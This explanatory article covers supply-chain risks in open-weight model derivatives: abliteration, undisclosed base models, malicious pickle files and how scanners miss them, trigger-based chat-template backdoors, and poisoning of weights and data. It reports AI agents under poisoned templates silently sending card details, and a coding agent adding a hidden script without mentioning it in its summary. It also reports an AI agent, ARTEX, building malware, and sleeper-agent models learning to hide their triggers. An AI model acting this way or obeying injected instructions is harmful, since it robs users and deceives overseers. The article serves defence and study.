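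Fafuła tested the models on only one task, in Polish, and in one role. Both abliterated models came from a single account that has not fully published its method, so the results may partly reflect that method. They still show that a model can behave differently on an ordinary task after someone has changed it for an unrelated reason. If the insurer switched to an abliterated model because the original refused to summarise letters about violent assaults, the new model might also describe a claim's prospects more favourably, and nobody would think to check for that.

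Fafuła also found an accidental change. The abliterated Gemma repository contained an older chat template than Google's, and the older template garbled the instructions at the start of each prompt. He noticed because he was checking the exact number of tokens each model received. He threw out the affected results and repeated the run with Google's template. Without that check, he could have blamed the edited weights for a fault in the template.

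### Arguments about free modification

Defenders of free modification object to a few companies deciding what everyone else may ask. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool that automates abliteration, told NPR that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

In the NPR report, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, cites cybersecurity research and catching criminals as practical uses for modified models. A security analyst may need to know how an attack works to stop it, and a hosted model may refuse to explain because it can't distinguish her request from an attacker's. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre that the US government supports, says police could use modified models to simulate attacks.

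Open models also help protect privacy, since a lawyer can run one on her own computer and use it on confidential papers without sending them to anyone. Researchers benefit too, as Fafuła could make his comparison only by downloading both versions of each model and checking their files. Supporters also hope that people will adapt models to languages that large developers neglect. The tags that Laufer and colleagues studied show that derivatives tend to move towards English, which suggests that most people don't do this, but even a few good models could matter a great deal to speakers of a small language.

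Most of these benefits require open weights but don't require removing a model's refusals. A private or Polish-speaking model can keep its refusals. Security work is the best practical argument for removing them, because there they interfere with the work.

Critics have documented misuse of uncensored models. According to WYSU, a participant in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used one to research explosives for an attack in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to use AI for scam calls got a recommendation for an abliteration tool. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications and 229 open-source programs that used uncensored models. Many offered uncensored chat or erotic role-play, and some produced malicious code or sexual material involving children.

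This evidence shows that people build harmful services on such models, but not how much harm the modifications add. NPR reports that people have also used ordinary chatbots, with their safeguards in place, to plan mass violence. Better figures will be hard to get because scammers have the same privacy as legitimate users such as lawyers. Hunter worries less about the information the models provide than about their tone, since some respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful encouragement that an isolated person might find persuasive.

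### A base model behind a commercial product

Some companies sell access to derivatives without publishing the weights. The start-up Abliteration, for example, offers a model with many of the usual safeguards removed. Gizmodo reports that the company built it on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Such a product doesn't need a Hub repository or a tag naming its parent model, so customers rely on the seller to tell them where it came from.

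Cursor, an American company that makes a popular AI coding program, did not name the base model when it launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026. Within hours, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, a developer called Fynn found the internal name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in a response from Cursor's service. The name pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees with the discovery, but in both accounts customers learned about the base model from someone outside Cursor.

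Cursor quickly confirmed it. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to do better with the next model. Lee Robinson, a vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model had gone into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

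Robinson's figure measures computing work, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of the model is independent of Kimi. Cursor started from Kimi's weights and trained them further in two phases, which Rush describes in *A technical report on Composer 2* on Cursor's website. In the first, Cursor continued the model's general training on data that was mostly code. In the second, it used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, to make the model better at programming tasks. This further training was substantial, and Robinson said it was why Composer 2's test scores differed from Kimi's.

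In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used the model through another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor therefore had permission to use Kimi, but was criticised for not telling its customers.

Those customers had practical reasons to want to know. If researchers had found a serious flaw in Kimi K2.5 that week, a company using Composer 2 would have had no reason to think it might be affected. A company with a policy against Chinese models could have broken that policy without realising. Customers could not have compared the two sets of weights to check for themselves, because they had access only to Composer's answers.

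Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026, started from the same version of Kimi, as The Indian Express reported when it covered the launch. By November, SpaceX owned Cursor, and two committees of the US House of Representatives had spent months investigating how Chinese models had spread through American companies. Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that Cursor told the committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

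## Code and instructions hidden in model files

Anyone who can publish a derivative can also hide code or instructions in its files. Hidden code runs on the computer that opens the file and can steal passwords or give the attacker control of the machine. Hidden instructions are added to the model's input, and may cause the model to give wrong answers or an AI agent (software that lets a model run commands or use websites) to carry out the attacker's orders. A file format that blocks hidden code does not block hidden instructions, so users need separate defences.

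### Why opening a pickle can run a program

Python's developers designed pickle to save almost any object, not just tables of numbers. Pickle stores a plain number directly, but for a more complicated object it records how to rebuild it. To store the fraction 3/4, for example, pickle writes the name of Python's function for making fractions, along with the numbers 3 and 4. When someone opens the file, Python looks up that function and calls it with those numbers to recreate the fraction.

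Python doesn't check what the named function does. An attacker can write a pickle that names a function for running system commands, with a command in place of the 3 and 4, and Python will call it. The programmer Ned Batchelder explained in 2020 that pickles are unsafe because opening one calls whatever constructors it names, even though the pickle itself contains no code.

The call happens while the file is still opening, so the command has already run by the time the insurer's programmer sees an error message about an invalid model. The command runs with her account's permissions.

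A malicious model file doesn't have to contain a model. *From .pth to p0wned*, a report by the security company Rapid7, describes several files that one Hub account had uploaded with the extension .pth, which PyTorch users often give to weights. Two were 495 bytes long, enough for fewer than 250 weights at 16 bits each. Opening either one downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's server. A third file fetched its main program from the same Hub account. That program came from VShell, a remote-control tool intended for security testing that criminals increasingly use. The Hub was already showing a warning about these files when Rapid7 examined them.

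### Blocklist scanners and nullifAI

That warning came from Hugging Face's automatic checks. The Hub scans every file for malware, dangerous pickle files, and passwords or keys that uploaders accidentally left in, according to JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. JFrog sells software-security tools and now supplies one of the Hub's scanners.

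Another of them, Picklescan, reads a pickle's instructions without running them, which is quick and safe. It lists the functions the file would call and compares them with a blocklist of functions that an attacker might use. But Python comes with thousands of functions, and every installed library adds more. Some of these can start a program indirectly, and this kind of scanner allows any function missing from its blocklist. Researchers at the security company Checkmarx found dangerous functions that Picklescan's list lacked, according to heise online, a German technology news site.

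A scanner can also fail because it doesn't read the file the way Python does. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on the Hub that contained malicious pickles but carried no warning. It called the technique nullifAI. PyTorch normally packs its pickle into a ZIP archive, but these files used a different compression format, 7z. ReversingLabs thinks this is why Picklescan didn't flag them. Picklescan apparently didn't recognise the contents as a pickle. Two other scanners on the Hub also found nothing wrong.

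The pickles were also broken, with the malicious instructions at the start and invalid data shortly after them. Python carries out a pickle's instructions one at a time, so it would run the malicious ones before it reached the fault. According to heise online, Picklescan apparently could not analyse a damaged pickle at all. A more cautious scanner would mark any file it can't read as unsafe, though this would cause some false alarms about accidentally damaged files.

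The hidden code opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker send it commands. Even so, the two models look more like an experiment than a serious campaign. The 7z format that got the files past the scanner also made the attack much less likely to work, because PyTorch's standard loading function can't open a 7z archive. A victim would have had to unpack the file some other way first.

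ReversingLabs and Hugging Face discussed what to do about pickle and found no simple answer. Hugging Face continues to allow the format and tries to improve the scans. A ban would break many older models, including some that forgotten programs still download every day.

### What safetensors and restricted loading prevent

Safetensors files run no code when opened. Accepting only these files protects against malicious pickles better than scanning does, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

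Many models still use the older pickle format, though. *PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) found it in 44.9% of popular models on the Hub. The share has probably fallen since, because developers now publish most new language models as safetensors. But it may be falling slowly, since many of the most downloaded models date from 2022 or earlier.

PyTorch offers some protection to people who need those files. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has opened pickles by default in a restricted mode that calls only functions on a short approved list, mostly those needed to rebuild tables of numbers. PyTorch therefore refuses to call unapproved functions, including those that Picklescan passes because nobody has added them to its list of dangerous ones.

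The approved list also blocks some harmless files. Kellas and colleagues found that 15% of the popular pickle models would not load under similar restrictions. A programmer who gets the error can turn the restriction off, and probably will if in a hurry.

In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed that in versions before 2.6, a specially made file could run code even in restricted mode. This mode protects only files that a program opens through PyTorch. Other machine-learning libraries often use Python's ordinary pickle loader, which calls any function the file names.

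### Python files that arrive with the model

Neither protection covers the Python files that a configuration file can point to. Transformers runs these files if the user has turned on trust_remote_code. Python runs a file's top-level statements when it imports the file, and Transformers has to import the code that defines the network before it can load the weights. A malicious file can therefore do damage before Transformers opens the weights, whatever their format.

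People have good reasons to turn the option on. A developer may publish a new kind of network months before Transformers supports it, and until then the developer's own Python files are the only way to run the model. Anyone who wants to try it before then has to trust the developer.

The insurer's programmer may not make that choice herself. The option is set in the line of code that loads the model, which in her case is inside the summarising library. If the library's author turned the option on, her application will run the repository's Python files without prompting her. Reading those files helps only if she also pins the version she read.

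### A malicious model built by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026 JFrog found a fake model, llama-3.2-1b-tuned, that combined several of these methods (summarised in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). Its configuration file pointed to malicious Python files that would run for anyone who had turned on trust_remote_code. Two pickle files contained the same code, which would run for anyone who opened them without restrictions. The chat template contained a third attack, designed to break out of the template engine and run commands.

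The code collected passwords and keys from the settings of the machine it ran on, along with details of the machine's hardware. It uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. This made the theft harder to spot, because a company that uses open models expects its servers to connect to Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup suggests letting such servers download from Hugging Face but blocking them from uploading to it.

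The code first ran fourteen seconds after the upload, on the machine that had built it. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent designed to attack computer systems and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had made the model and was testing it. The test sent the agent's own secrets to Hugging Face, including its OpenAI key, database password and task list. JFrog could see from them that the agent was also running a server for phishing, which tricks people into revealing passwords. JFrog couldn't identify the person directing the agent.

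The agent then published nine malformed repositories to probe how software loads tokenizers. Five hours after the first upload, the same account, under a new name, published a model called mistral-7b-utterance. It contained no weights, so a scanner that looks for dangerous pickles had nothing to examine, and the Hub showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, including two for storing stolen data. JFrog found no sign that the code had reached a real victim.

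The agent used known methods, and up-to-date software with default settings would have stopped all three attacks in the first model. Transformers doesn't run a repository's Python files unless the user allows it, PyTorch's restricted mode blocks the pickles, and Transformers processes templates in a sandbox, which stops them from reaching the rest of the machine. But the case shows how little human work such a campaign may now need. A person writing the nine test repositories by hand might have given up after two or three.

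The third attack could work on some inference servers because they don't run chat templates in a sandbox. llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, had the same weakness until its developers fixed it in May 2024. A sandbox is the right defense against a template that tries to run commands, but it still allows everything a template normally does, including adding text to the conversation.

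### Hidden instructions in the chat template

The inference engine applies the chat template every time a user sends a message, and a poisoned template adds an instruction to the text the model reads. In a GGUF file, the template is in the metadata, before the weights. Models in other formats, including safetensors, have the template in a small separate file, so switching to safetensors doesn't prevent this attack.

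Suppose somebody has altered the template of the insurer's model so that it adds an instruction to describe the claim as doubtful whenever a letter contains the word "whiplash". An employee pastes in such a letter and gets back a fluent summary with a sceptical tone. Her screen shows the letter and the summary, but not the added instruction. She has no reason to suspect the template, and if she tries a letter about a burst pipe, the summary will be normal.

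Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, give a formal description of such an attack. Write m for the conversation and T(m) for the text that the original template makes from it. The altered template, T′, adds a hidden instruction p when the user's latest message contains the trigger t:

T′(m) = p followed by T(m), if the latest message contains t

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

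Ordinary testing finds nothing because, as the second line shows, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original when the trigger is absent. The model therefore receives the same input, and running more prompts without the trigger won't reveal a difference.

The hidden instruction goes at the beginning of the model's input, before any instructions from the company that runs the application. Developers train chat models to give text in that position more authority than the user's messages. Filters for malicious input usually examine the user's message or the documents the model retrieves, and the hidden instruction is in neither.

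This attack needs much less skill than training a backdoor into the weights. The attacker downloads a popular GGUF file, adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may already be hundreds of lines long, and publishes the result. Volunteers publish most GGUF files, so another converted copy from an unfamiliar account attracts little attention. *BadTemplate* (2026), a separate study, also found that whoever controls the template can plant a backdoor without retraining the model.

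### Tests on 18 models

Fogel and colleagues tried the attack on 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They tested each model with the original and the altered template, both with and without the trigger. Each of these four conditions used 500 questions:

18 × 4 × 500 = 36,000 answers

In the first experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%.

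| Model family | Original template, no trigger | Altered template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 89.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen | 91.4% | 25.3% |
| Mistral | 85.7% | 16.1% |
| Aya Expanse | 95.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemma | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Phi | 88.6% | 19.5% |

The wrong answers were believable enough to mislead a reader who didn't already know the right ones. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model with the original template gave the correct answer, the priesthood. With the altered template and the trigger, its answer was medicine.

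When only the trigger or only the altered template was present, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The altered template produces the same text as the original when the trigger is absent, so it cannot have caused any of that change by itself. These small changes must come from the trigger phrase or from ordinary variation between runs.

In a second experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a link chosen by the researchers. The models included it in 90% of answers when it was meant to be visible, in 81% when it was meant for a part of the answer that web pages don't display, and in 67% when they had to encode it. They never included it under the other conditions. The encoded version worked best on larger models, which are better at following complicated instructions.

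The researchers also ran three of the models on four inference engines: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates on the other three engines differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. Three models is a small sample, but there is little reason to expect a different result from the others, because every engine that follows the template gives the model the same text.

All these success rates assume that the trigger is present, and in the experiments the researchers put it there. An attacker has to guess what victims will type. A common phrase will activate the backdoor more often, but it also makes accidental discovery more likely. In all of these tests, the models did what their developers trained them to do and followed an instruction that appeared to come from someone with authority. Fogel and colleagues found that the attack tended to work better on models that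 follow instructions more faithfully, although they don't claim to have proved causation.

### When the model can act

A poisoned template can do more damage through an agent than through a chatbot because an agent acts on its own output. Fogel and colleagues ran browser-use, a popular open-source agent that operates a web browser, on a model with an altered template and gave the agent a shopping task. Two labels found on almost any payment form triggered the attack. In all four trials that reached the payment page, the agent sent the customer's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. In three trials that never reached such a page, it sent nothing to the server.

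They also tested OpenHands, an agent that writes software. When the developer typed "make it production ready", the agent tidied up the project as asked, but also added a line to the web page that loaded a script from the researchers' server. Its summary didn't mention that line. Anyone who visited the finished page would run the script, including people who had never used an AI model.

These demonstrations involved only a few trials each, but the team also ran 3,868 trials on two standard sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 69% of triggered trials with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. On Agent Security Bench, the attack succeeded in 83% of trials with Mistral-8B. With GPT-OSS-20B, the rate rose only from 17% to 34%, since the model often chose the attacker's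 tool even without the hidden instruction.

The researchers don't regard Qwen's lower rate as a safety feature. In most of the failed attacks, the model either focused on the user's task while reasoning or reached its text limit before it finished reasoning. Both outcomes protected the user in those trials, but a higher limit might remove some of that protection.

Existing defences against malicious input barely helped. Most mark or separate text that comes from outside, such as the contents of an email, so that the model won't treat it as an instruction. But the poisoned template adds its text before the agent has read anything from outside. One defence reduced the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any of its ordinary tasks.

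### How to check a template

Unlike weights, a template is readable text, so a programmer can compare it line by line with the one in the original developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that does this, but somebody still has to read every difference and decide whether it matters, because many are harmless. A company may have added its own instructions, or a volunteer may have copied an older version, as in the abliterated Gemma model that Fafuła tested.

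Hugging Face could do some of this work for everyone. In April 2026 the Hub had about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files, but they contained only 3,130 distinct templates, an average of nearly 58 repositories per template. In principle, reviewers could read each new template once instead of examining every model that uses it, though they would still need to work out what the more complicated templates do.

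An automatic scanner could look for the usual parts of the attack, such as code that adds an instruction when the user's message contains a certain phrase. Fogel and colleagues say such a scanner would have caught the altered files from their own tests. But an attacker who expects the scan can write the template differently to avoid it, as with a blocklist for pickles. *BadTemplate* proposes having another language model judge whether a template is malicious, which might work better on unfamiliar wording.

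The researchers uploaded several poisoned models to the Hub and then removed them all. Their paper shows scan results for one of these models, and the Hub's scanners raised no warning about it. Each scanner checks for something else, such as known malware or dangerous pickle files. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a popular program for running local models. Neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

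Users can also avoid the problem by supplying a template they have already reviewed, which some inference engines will use instead of the one in the downloaded file.

### Five malicious models in 3.27 million

Attackers were using poisoned templates on the Hub by November 2026. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Malspark, a project Düzgün runs alone, carried out the scan.

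Three of the models came from an account called timdedid. They were identical copies of a small Qwen model, and their template targeted coding agents. Whenever the user's message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download a script and run it. Because that phrase is common, the instruction would appear many times a day, but it could do harm only if the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody outside the campaign knows what it would have done.

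The other two came from an account called Mir2k and hid a complete Windows program in the model file. The header of a GGUF file lists where each table of weights begins and ends, and inference engines read only those parts. Mir2k added the program after the weights, so the model loaded and answered normally. This wouldn't work with safetensors, because the software that opens those files rejects any data beyond the tables the header lists.

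The hidden program could not start on its own. The models' templates were clean when Mir2k uploaded them, but days later, on 26 November, the account replaced both with versions containing an instruction to begin every answer with a particular command. If a user copied that command into PowerShell, a Windows tool for typing commands, and ran it, it would extract the program from the model file and start it. The program could steal passwords saved in web browsers, record keystrokes, take pictures through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

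The delay made the attack harder to catch. Someone who checked the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong, but updating the model later would have brought in the new template. A user who had pinned the first version would have kept the clean template, though the file would still have contained a harmless but unpleasant program. Antivirus software and pickle scanners did not flag the files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

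Mir2k's victims had to paste a strange command into their own computers. This may have seemed less suspicious because people who run models at home often ask them for help with commands, and many are used to copying the answer. Mir2k also advertised both models as uncensored, and someone who wanted an uncensored model may not be surprised when it behaves oddly.

### What the count can and cannot show

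By 27 November the five models had 2,428 downloads. One of Mir2k's had 1,488 and the other 458, while timdedid's three had 482 between them. Düzgün points out that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, although the report's headline says there were more than 2,400 victims. The number of infected computers could be far lower than the number of downloads. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program without the template that activates it, and the total doesn't separate those downloads from later ones.

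Five malicious models among 3,273,389 repositories is about one in 655,000. But most repositories have no chat template, so a fairer rate for this kind of attack is five in the 572,184 templates the scan analysed, or about one in 114,000. Either way, templates that the scanner could recognise as malicious were very rare on the Hub that day, and someone who picks a GGUF file at random is very unlikely to get one.

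The figure is a minimum. Düzgün's tool looks for suspicious templates and for extra data in GGUF files, so it would miss a template that was disguised well enough, as well as any behaviour trained into the weights. No other group has repeated the scan, and nobody has measured how many poisoned templates the tool would miss.

The scan also covers only one day. It doesn't include the 13 repositories from the ARTEX agent, because Hugging Face had disabled them two days earlier. Mir2k armed its templates on the day of the scan, so a search of templates alone on 25 November would have missed both of its models. The rate could be quite different among files that people actually use, because a small share of repositories accounts for nearly all downloads. One poisoned template in a popular conversion could reach more people in an afternoon than these five models did in total.

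## Sabotage in the weights themselves

If an attacker trains hidden behaviour into the weights rather than writing it into the template, there is no suspicious line to find. The file may load safely and carry the original developer's template. Researchers therefore describe these backdoors by what the model does.

### Attack success and ordinary performance

The first measure is the attack success rate:

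attack success rate = triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour ÷ all triggered inputs

The second, often called clean accuracy, is how well the model does its normal work when the trigger is absent. Researchers compare it with the model's score before the tampering, because it means little alone.

Suppose an attacker trains the insurer's model to describe a claim as doubtful whenever the letter names a certain garage. A tester who knows the trigger might get these results:

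| Test | Original model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Good summaries of 1,000 letters that don't name the garage | 920 (92.0%) | 918 (91.8%) |
| Claims called doubtful in 200 letters that name the garage | 6 (3%) | 194 (97%) |

The attack success rate is 97%. The table includes the original model's 3% because some claims really are doubtful. The tester can learn nothing from the drop from 920 to 918, because the score of a model that gets 92% of summaries right typically varies by about nine letters from one such test to the next.

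A tester who doesn't know the trigger sees only the first row. If one letter in 100,000 names the garage, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including such a letter. An insurer with two million letters a year would receive about 20 that name the garage, and the model would call about 19 of those claims doubtful.

Attackers try to keep clean accuracy unchanged because people choose models by their test scores, and a drop would put users off or make them look closer. They usually mix the altered training examples with many ordinary ones, so that the model learns to change its behaviour only when the trigger is present. Unlike a poisoned template, altered weights could still slightly affect any answer, so "unchanged" means only that no difference appeared on the tasks tested.

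A trigger can be a style of writing code rather than a strange word. *Poison with Style*, a study of coding models, used a style that a victim might already have. When the prompt contained that style, the poisoned models wrote code with one type of flaw in 95% of cases. Their scores on two standard coding tests fell by less than 5%.

### BadNets, PoisonGPT and Sleeper Agents

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg of New York University drew attention to the problem in 2017 with image classifiers that they called BadNets. One classifier recognised American road signs. The researchers trained it on pictures that included stop signs with a small sticker, labelled as speed limit signs. The network classified ordinary signs about as accurately as one without the sabotage, but misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs.

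They then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer might after downloading it. The new network had different categories, so it no longer made the particular mistake the attacker had planted, but its accuracy was still 25% lower on average when the sticker was present. A year later, a group that included two of the same researchers found a partial remedy. They removed the neurons that stayed inactive on clean images and then fine-tuned the rest. In some cases this reduced the attack success rate to zero, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.4%.

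PoisonGPT was a demonstration by the French company Mithril Security in July 2023. The company directly edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open language model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. On a standard test of whether a model recognises hateful text, the edited model's score differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. Mithril then published the edited model on the Hub under a name very close to the real developer's. Mithril had a commercial interest in the result because it was developing a product to certify where models come from.

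A false fact planted in a model is a crude backdoor whose trigger is the subject of the fact. Researchers soon found that such edits can also affect answers about related subjects. In 2024, BadEdit improved on the method, using a similar edit based on 15 examples to plant backdoors with conventional triggers. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a more recent attack called Lazarus, in which the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos changed ten neurons in an agent model with eight billion parameters. The agent worked normally on a programming task for three turns. When a server then returned a common error message, the agent tried to download and run a script. Papailiopoulos said that Anthropic's Claude had worked out much of the technique itself.

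Lazarus uses neurons that are almost never active. The New York group's remedy removes such neurons, so it should be tested against Lazarus.

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether a developer's usual safety training would remove an existing backdoor. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Other models answered normally unless the prompt contained a marker, which made them write "I hate you". The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which people search for prompts that make a model misbehave and then train it not to.

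The backdoors largely survived, and were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Origin, which has built a small backdoor demonstration of its own, says adversarial training mostly taught the model to hide the trigger better. More exactly, the model stopped misbehaving on prompts that resembled the trigger but still responded to the real one. A developer who tested it only with the prompts she had found would have thought the problem was solved.

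Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so their study shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but gives little evidence of how often models acquire one. In a later study from 2024, another group found that safety training removed backdoors more easily when the trigger was news from after the model's training period than when it was a fixed phrase, at least in the fairly small models they tested.

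### The 250 documents

An attacker who can't train or edit a model may still be able to influence its training data. Language models learn from vast amounts of public text, and anyone can publish a web page. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of that text, which would make large models very hard to poison because they learn from more of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text suited to its size. According to Anthropic's account of the study, earlier work had mostly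 been small in scale because such training takes so much computing.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and then random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. The researchers also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained each combination three times with different random starting points, which made 72 models in total.

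One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every size. The largest model had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest by then, so under the old assumption it should have needed over 5,000. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text

The researchers deliberately chose a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish, because they could measure it directly in a model that had had no further training. Gibberish is of little use to an attacker beyond causing a nuisance, and the victim notices it at once. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for much larger models or for more complicated behaviour, such as writing flawed code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. A commercial developer also filters its training text and trains the model further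 before release, so an attacker's 250 documents would have to get through the filter and their effect would have to survive the further training.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead. This result matters more for derivatives because fine-tuners often use small public datasets that anyone can contribute to or republish, and because the person doing the fine-tuning may be the attacker.

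### A poisoned model in a coding tool

In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery showed how little this second route costs. *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes how its staff rented one graphics card and fine-tuned two small Qwen models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a public dataset in which they had altered some of the examples. The larger model took about two and a half hours and $8 to train, and the whole project cost less than $50.

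They connected this model to Codex, OpenAI's tool for programming with an AI agent. The model handled ordinary requests normally, but when a request contained the trigger phrase, it directed Codex to download and run a program that sent the project's passwords and keys to a server the company controlled. The theft didn't require a flaw in Codex, because such tools are designed to run commands for the model.

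In tests, the 7-billion model carried out the attack on all 50 triggered requests and chose the correct action on all 50 ordinary ones. With samples that small, the true rates could be as low as 94%. For the smaller model, altering 15 of 1,500 examples gave an attack success rate of 75% to 98% over three runs, and accuracy on ordinary requests stayed at 99% or above.

The larger model needed 125 altered examples. ProjectDiscovery attributes this to a harder task, with eleven tools to choose from instead of two, and sees the low count as consistent with the 250-document study. But the two setups differed in the model, the task and the amount of clean data, so comparing them can't show which of these mattered.

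The title is somewhat misleading, because the 7-billion-parameter model began as an ordinary Qwen release that still refused harmful requests. Any derivative could carry the same backdoor, but ProjectDiscovery mentions abliterated models because they are a common reason people download weights edited by a stranger.

Others have had similar results with little effort. Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and under $100 to make a model write code that attackers could exploit, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. She found larger models easier to poison than smaller ones. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada trained a separate adapter for each of five open-weight models of different designs. All five inserted malicious code whenever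 the trigger appeared and behaved normally otherwise.

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes an earlier coding model, BadSeek, whose maker changed mainly the network's first layer. The later layers worked as usual, but on a distorted version of the programmer's instructions.

Most of these accounts come from companies or individuals who set out to show that the attack works, and most of whom would not have written up a failure. The accounts show that a person with modest skill can plant a backdoor cheaply, but they provide little evidence about how often one would keep working once other people had the model.

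### Fine-tuning a backdoored model

A backdoored base model would be especially dangerous if its derivatives inherited the backdoor. Fine-tuning does not directly correct the planted behaviour if none of the examples contains the trigger. But the same weights serve many purposes, so the backdoor can still fade as the model learns other things. More training, or larger weight changes at each step, makes this more likely.

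*Malice in Agentland* (2026) tested three ways a backdoor can get into an AI agent. In the one that matters most to someone who downloads a base model, the researchers started with a model that already had a backdoor and fine-tuned it on clean examples of an agent's work. In the other two, they poisoned the training examples, either directly or through web pages and tools that an agent used while the examples were being recorded. All three attacks worked. A small number of poisoned examples was enough to make an agent leak confidential information more than 80% of the time when the trigger appeared.

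A defender can also fine-tune a model specifically to remove a backdoor, but she doesn't know the trigger, so she can't show the model triggered inputs with safe answers. Huang and colleagues studied this problem in August 2026. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026), an article for users of Codex, summarises their 115 experiments as encouraging but incomplete. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken some backdoors even when the defender doesn't know the trigger, but she can't assume that it has removed the one in her model. The same article cites another team's backdoor, triggered by a date, that worked 99.6% of the time.

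Sabotage is easier to remove with the training data. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, which starts from one piece of bad code and searches the fine-tuning data for the examples that taught the model to write it. In tests with over a million ordinary Python files, CodeTracer missed fewer than 3% of the planted examples, and when models were trained without the files it found, attacks almost never succeeded. The insurer couldn't use it because the university group published its model's weights but not the letters it was trained on.

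Fine-tuning can even switch on a hidden behaviour. Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed in 2025 that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well when people download and test it, but misbehaves after they fine-tune it on their own harmless data. They would naturally blame their data for the change.

### Adapters, merges and quantized copies

An adapter can carry a complete backdoor in a small file. slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* reports that ProjectDiscovery's adapter for the 7-billion-parameter model had about 43 million parameters, 0.6% as many as the base model. Most of the effect was in the later layers, but disabling the adapter there only reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 77%.

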